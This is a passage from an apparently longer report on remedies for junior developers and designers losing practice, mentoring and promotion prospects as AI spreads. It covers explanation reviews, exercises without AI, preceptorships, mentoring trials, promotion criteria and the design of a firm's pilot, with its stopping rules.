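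In a 20-minute review, a senior could ask what the junior gave to AI, what output they rejected and how they checked the rest. Weekly reviews for the 30 design juniors would take ten hours of senior time, or 12 minutes each if the department's 50 seniors shared the work equally. If only the two or three seniors who are good at teaching did the reviews, each would spend at least three hours a week on them.

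Asking for explanations also avoids an argument about who wrote what. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 mentors and organisers from Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software under a mentor. Some projects restricted AI-written code, but mentors found it almost impossible to prove that a person had used AI. Other projects required newcomers to understand whatever they submitted. A mentor could check that by asking why they had done something a particular way and how they had tested it, and newcomers also learned from the conversation.

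The method can fail in several ways. One mentor asked newcomers to explain a change and received an AI-generated answer, so it is safer to ask in a live conversation. Another mentor ran extra tests whenever someone disclosed AI use, and estimated that this added 20–30% to review time. One organisation left the programme because it could not cope with the extra work. Xing and colleagues advise organisations to set aside mentors' time in advance and to limit how many submissions each newcomer can have open. They interviewed only mentors, so the study does not measure how much newcomers learned.

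*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports an experiment with 78 beginners that suggests software can do some of the questioning. Participants had 90 minutes to build an app for choosing courses. One group had no AI, and another could use it freely. A third had to explain each piece of AI-written code, and a second AI model judged the explanation before the code went into the app. Everyone then lost access to AI and had 30 minutes to repair a fault that the researcher had introduced.

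| Group | Average time to build the app | Score for the app | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 65% | 69% |
| Free use of AI | 48 minutes | 92% | 23% |
| AI with explanations | 65 minutes | 89% | 62% |

People who explained their code took about a third longer than those who used AI freely, but far more of them could repair the app afterwards. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference in the share who could repair it could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 63 percentage points. The test also favoured the people who had explained their code, because the software had asked them how it handled changes to the app's data, and the fault was in that part. A fault elsewhere would have been a fairer test of whether they understood the whole app.

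Most of the explanations the second model rejected only repeated the instruction or the names in the code. At first, 72% of the group found the questions annoying or obstructive. A firm that used such software on every small change would probably teach its juniors to write whatever explanation the software accepts.

#### Exercises without AI

Regular exercises without AI directly restore some of the practice, but they are slow. On one of the tasks set by Bergh and Vassar, students without AI took 11.4 minutes and those with ChatGPT took 5.9. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. People who can't remember their code will find it harder to correct, although remembering a line is far from knowing whether it is right.

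Juniors may not need to avoid AI for the whole exercise. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later skill depended more closely on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked AI for help. In the business exercise set by Cruces and colleagues, heavy users of AI later did substantially better without it only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. A junior could therefore attempt a problem alone, write down an answer and then ask AI to criticise it.

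An hour of exercises would take up 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The firm has to reduce juniors' other work by the same amount. Otherwise, they will do the exercises in the evening or quietly hand them to AI. The exercises should come from real work. For example, a junior designer could list the faults in an old checkout page and compare the list with customers' complaints.

#### Preceptors

Software firms could borrow a training method from nursing, in which an experienced nurse called a preceptor supervises a newcomer during ordinary shifts. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman, proposes that firms keep hiring junior developers and have senior engineers train them this way. It also calls for AI tools that record the reasoning behind a piece of work and reveal misunderstandings. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman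 Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes it as a peer-reviewed opinion piece, so the article argues for the method but does not test it.

Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University announced a programme of this kind in October 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Microsoft and CMU Team Up To Train Early Career Software Engineers*). The programme, called PRAISE, combines mentoring, practical experience and learning with AI (Hanselman, *AI Preceptorships with CMU's Dr Michael Hilton and Julia Gao*). It is too new to show whether its participants become better engineers.

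The main drawback is the senior time required, and LeadDev notes that preceptorships may slow development at first. Suppose 30 of the firm's 100 senior developers each spend six hours a week with two juniors. That covers all 60 juniors and takes 180 hours a week, the equivalent of 4.5 full-time seniors. The scheme will probably fail if the firm still judges those 30 people by how much code they produce, because teaching would then count against them.

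#### Employers that kept hiring juniors

Practice only helps juniors who are hired, and a few large employers say they are hiring more of them. IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring, including for software developers. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, argued that cutting junior jobs now risks a shortage of middle managers later (Fore, *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*, 2026). LaMoreaux also thinks recruits from competitors tend to cost more and take longer to learn how a company works.

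IBM has also rewritten the jobs. Junior software engineers will spend less time on routine code and more with customers, while junior human resources staff will step in where chatbots need help instead of answering every question. This could give juniors harder work sooner, but it doesn't guarantee faster promotion. At the consulting firm in Mayer's study, juniors now visit clients early instead of spending two to three years mostly on preparation, but their promotion still depends on a limited number of senior posts.

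IBM has not disclosed how many people it will hire, according to People Matters, so the size of the increase is unclear. Tripling entry-level hiring would add 400 people if IBM started from 200 recruits, but 4,000 if it started from 2,000. IBM cut its workforce of 270,000 by about 1% in 2025, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). Dropbox plans to expand its internship and graduate programmes by 25% because it considers young recruits better at using AI.

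Surveys of employers' plans for entry-level hiring give mixed results. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* cites a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 67% of chief executives said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) also reports that most firms will keep hiring for entry-level jobs. But Fore cites a Korn Ferry report in which 37% of organisations planned to replace early-career roles with AI. These are stated intentions, and payroll records are better evidence of what firms do. None of these employers has yet reported whether its new juniors learn faster or win promotion.

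### Weak networks

#### Assigned mentors

Mentoring has the best experimental support of these remedies, although the evidence comes from outside AI. *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* describes a 2019 trial with 591 new salespeople at US call centres. In some groups, the researchers randomly assigned mentors to about half of the recruits, whether or not they wanted one. In other groups, the researchers randomly assigned mentors only among recruits who had opted in. Each pair was supposed to meet for half an hour a week for four weeks and note down what they discussed.

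When recruits had no choice about mentoring, those assigned a mentor brought in 19% more revenue a day over their first two months than those without one. About 45% of the benefit lasted through their first six months. When mentoring was voluntary, having a mentor made no difference among the recruits who had asked for one. The 17% who declined were much weaker salespeople, and people like them gained most when the firm assigned them a mentor. That explains about a third of the difference between the compulsory and voluntary programmes. The rest may have come from recruits taking the compulsory programme more seriously, since they were also more likely to attend its meetings.

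The compulsory mentoring program cost $97,000 for 127 people, or about $760 each, and brought in an extra $536,000 in revenue over six months, though the profit was smaller. The mentors were experienced colleagues who could pass on knowledge but had no authority over the recruits and little power to get anyone promoted. Mentoring did not affect how many recruits stayed.

The better evidence on careers comes from universities. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues) evaluated mentoring workshops that assigned places at random. Women who got a place were more likely to stay in academia and to receive tenure. Neither trial shows that mentors protect people from the effects of AI, because neither compared people with high and low exposure to it.

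The firm of 240 could give every junior a mentor from outside their line of management. Four half-hour meetings for each of the 90 juniors would take 360 hours, counting both the mentor's and the junior's time. The firm should also ask each mentor to introduce the junior to two seniors who might later vouch for them. The most common mistake would be to offer mentors only to those who ask, since the juniors who most need one may be the least likely to ask.

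#### Pairing people across disciplines

When a junior designer and a junior developer build a small feature together, each can check what the other cannot and gains a contact in another department.

The evidence for such pairs is limited. Farach and colleagues cite an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams working with AI performed best, but they also cite research in which adding AI to teams often reduced communication and trust. Their own experiment at Gap mostly paired people from the same area of work, so it didn't test the idea. It does suggest giving pairs a fixed time to meet and letting them decide how to use AI.

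### Unfair promotion rules

AI makes how much a person produces a worse guide to whether they are ready for promotion. Suppose one junior developer completes 50 changes in a quarter that each take an hour to review, while another completes 35 that each take 20 minutes to review. A committee that counts only changes will promote the first, even though reviewing that developer's work took 50 hours of colleagues' time, compared with about 12 for the second.

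A fairer case for promotion would include the volume of the junior's work, two or three decisions they made, a sample of their reviews, and evidence that they had helped somebody else learn. The committee could ask the junior to explain one of the decisions in person. If each case takes five committee members an extra hour each, 20 candidates a year would add 100 hours of work.

Design needs its own standards because the number of screens or layouts is a poor measure of quality. A design candidate could show which versions they rejected and why, and how customers or clients responded to the one they chose. The committee should judge how well the candidate used or declined AI in their setting. An illustrator whose publishing clients forbid AI should not be marked down for not using it.

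There is almost no direct evidence on whether such rules work. Mentors in the call-centre trial volunteered on the understanding that taking part would look good for future promotions. This shows that a firm can reward teaching, but the trial didn't test the effect of the reward. People can also game any new measure. If the committee counts reviews, people will approve more changes without reading them, so it should read a few reviews closely instead. Fairer rules also don't create senior posts, so if the firm can afford only 18 promotions a year, they will change who gets promoted but not how many people do.

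#### Promoting a small group of heavy AI users

Some companies take nearly the opposite approach and reward the people who use AI most. The best-known survey on this comes from WRITER, which sells AI tools to businesses and whose head of human resources describes the results in HRreview's *AI is creating a two-tier workforce*. In the survey, 92% of senior executives said they were cultivating a group of AI "power-users", who make up roughly 4–5% of the workforce. Power-users were about three times as likely as their colleagues to have received a promotion or pay rise in the past year. 77% of executives said that employees who did not become proficient with AI would not be considered for promotions, rises or leadership roles.

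The threefold figure doesn't show that AI use led to any promotions, since people already likely to advance may take up AI first. WRITER also benefits if employees believe their careers depend on such tools. The heavy users were mostly in marketing, human resources, sales and customer support, so the survey provides little evidence about programmers or designers.

The practice may also provoke resistance. In the same survey, 29% of employees, and 44% of the youngest generation, admitted working against their company's AI strategy, mainly because they feared losing their jobs. A firm can still learn from its heavy users without promoting them for their usage. HRreview recommends having them write down what works and show it to colleagues. The firm could then reward that teaching as it would any other.

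### Testing a remedy

#### A trial with junior economists

A registered trial of an AI research tool is an example of a proper test. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) plan to randomly assign 128 people, mainly doctoral students and junior female economists, to two groups. Half will get a specialised tool that gives detailed feedback on their papers, like the help well-connected researchers get from colleagues. The other half will get feedback from a general-purpose AI. The trial began in 2026, runs until June 2028 and has no published results.

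Comparing the tool with ordinary AI is more useful than comparing it with nothing, because most researchers can already use a chatbot. The study team named its main measures in advance: papers submitted, papers published, job satisfaction and work-life balance. People in the comparison group will get the tool when the study ends, which gives them less reason to borrow it from someone else.

The trial is big enough to detect only a medium-sized effect, of about 0.5 standard deviations. Detecting a small effect of 0.2 would require 786 people. If the trial finds no clear difference, the tool could still help a little.

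#### A pilot at the firm of 240

Suppose the firm wants to test reviews in which juniors explain their work. It draws lots within each department, so that 30 software juniors and 15 design juniors start now and the other 45 start in six months. Everyone keeps the same AI tools and takes a test without AI before the pilot and again at the end.

The firm should include every junior, because mentoring would have looked useless in the call-centre trial if only volunteers had been tested. It can also avoid the problems at Gap by testing both groups at the same time of day, setting a test on which few people can get a perfect score, and reporting how many people in each group drop out. Each reviewer should work with only one group. Otherwise, a senior who gets used to asking good questions will ask them in both groups, and the reviews will look less useful than they are.

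Testing people beforehand makes a small pilot more sensitive. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the effect has to be about

2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) × √(1 − r²)

standard deviations, where n is the number of juniors in each group and r is the correlation between their scores on the two tests. With 45 in each group and no earlier test, the effect must be about 0.6. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7, an effect of about 0.4 is enough.

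#### When to stop

The firm should write down its conditions for stopping the pilot before it begins, while nobody has a result to defend. It can check for harm every month, but it should judge the benefit once, at the end. If managers look at the scores every month and declare success at the first good result, they will often be reacting to luck. The limits below are examples.

| When | What the firm finds | What it does |
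|---|---|---|
| Any month | Reviews take over an hour more per junior each week than planned | Shortens them or pauses the pilot |
| Any month | Other work waits more than three days for a reviewer | Pauses new reviews until the queue clears |
| Any month | Many juniors read out explanations written by AI | Asks them to demonstrate the work live |
| Six months | Scores are at least 0.3 standard deviations higher than in the other group, and review time is within the limit | Extends the reviews to everyone |
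| Six months | The difference is smaller than that | Stops and tries another remedy |

With 45 juniors in each group, the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations even with the earlier test, so the firm will sometimes drop a remedy that works or keep one that doesn't. It can reduce that risk by repeating the pilot with the next group of recruits.

The firm should also check why a gap has narrowed. If juniors have caught up only because seniors now spend so long on reviews that their own work has suffered, the remedy has shifted the problem from juniors to seniors. If juniors' scores improve but they still wait as long for promotion two or three years later, the firm should look again at the committee's rules and at how many senior posts it has to fill.
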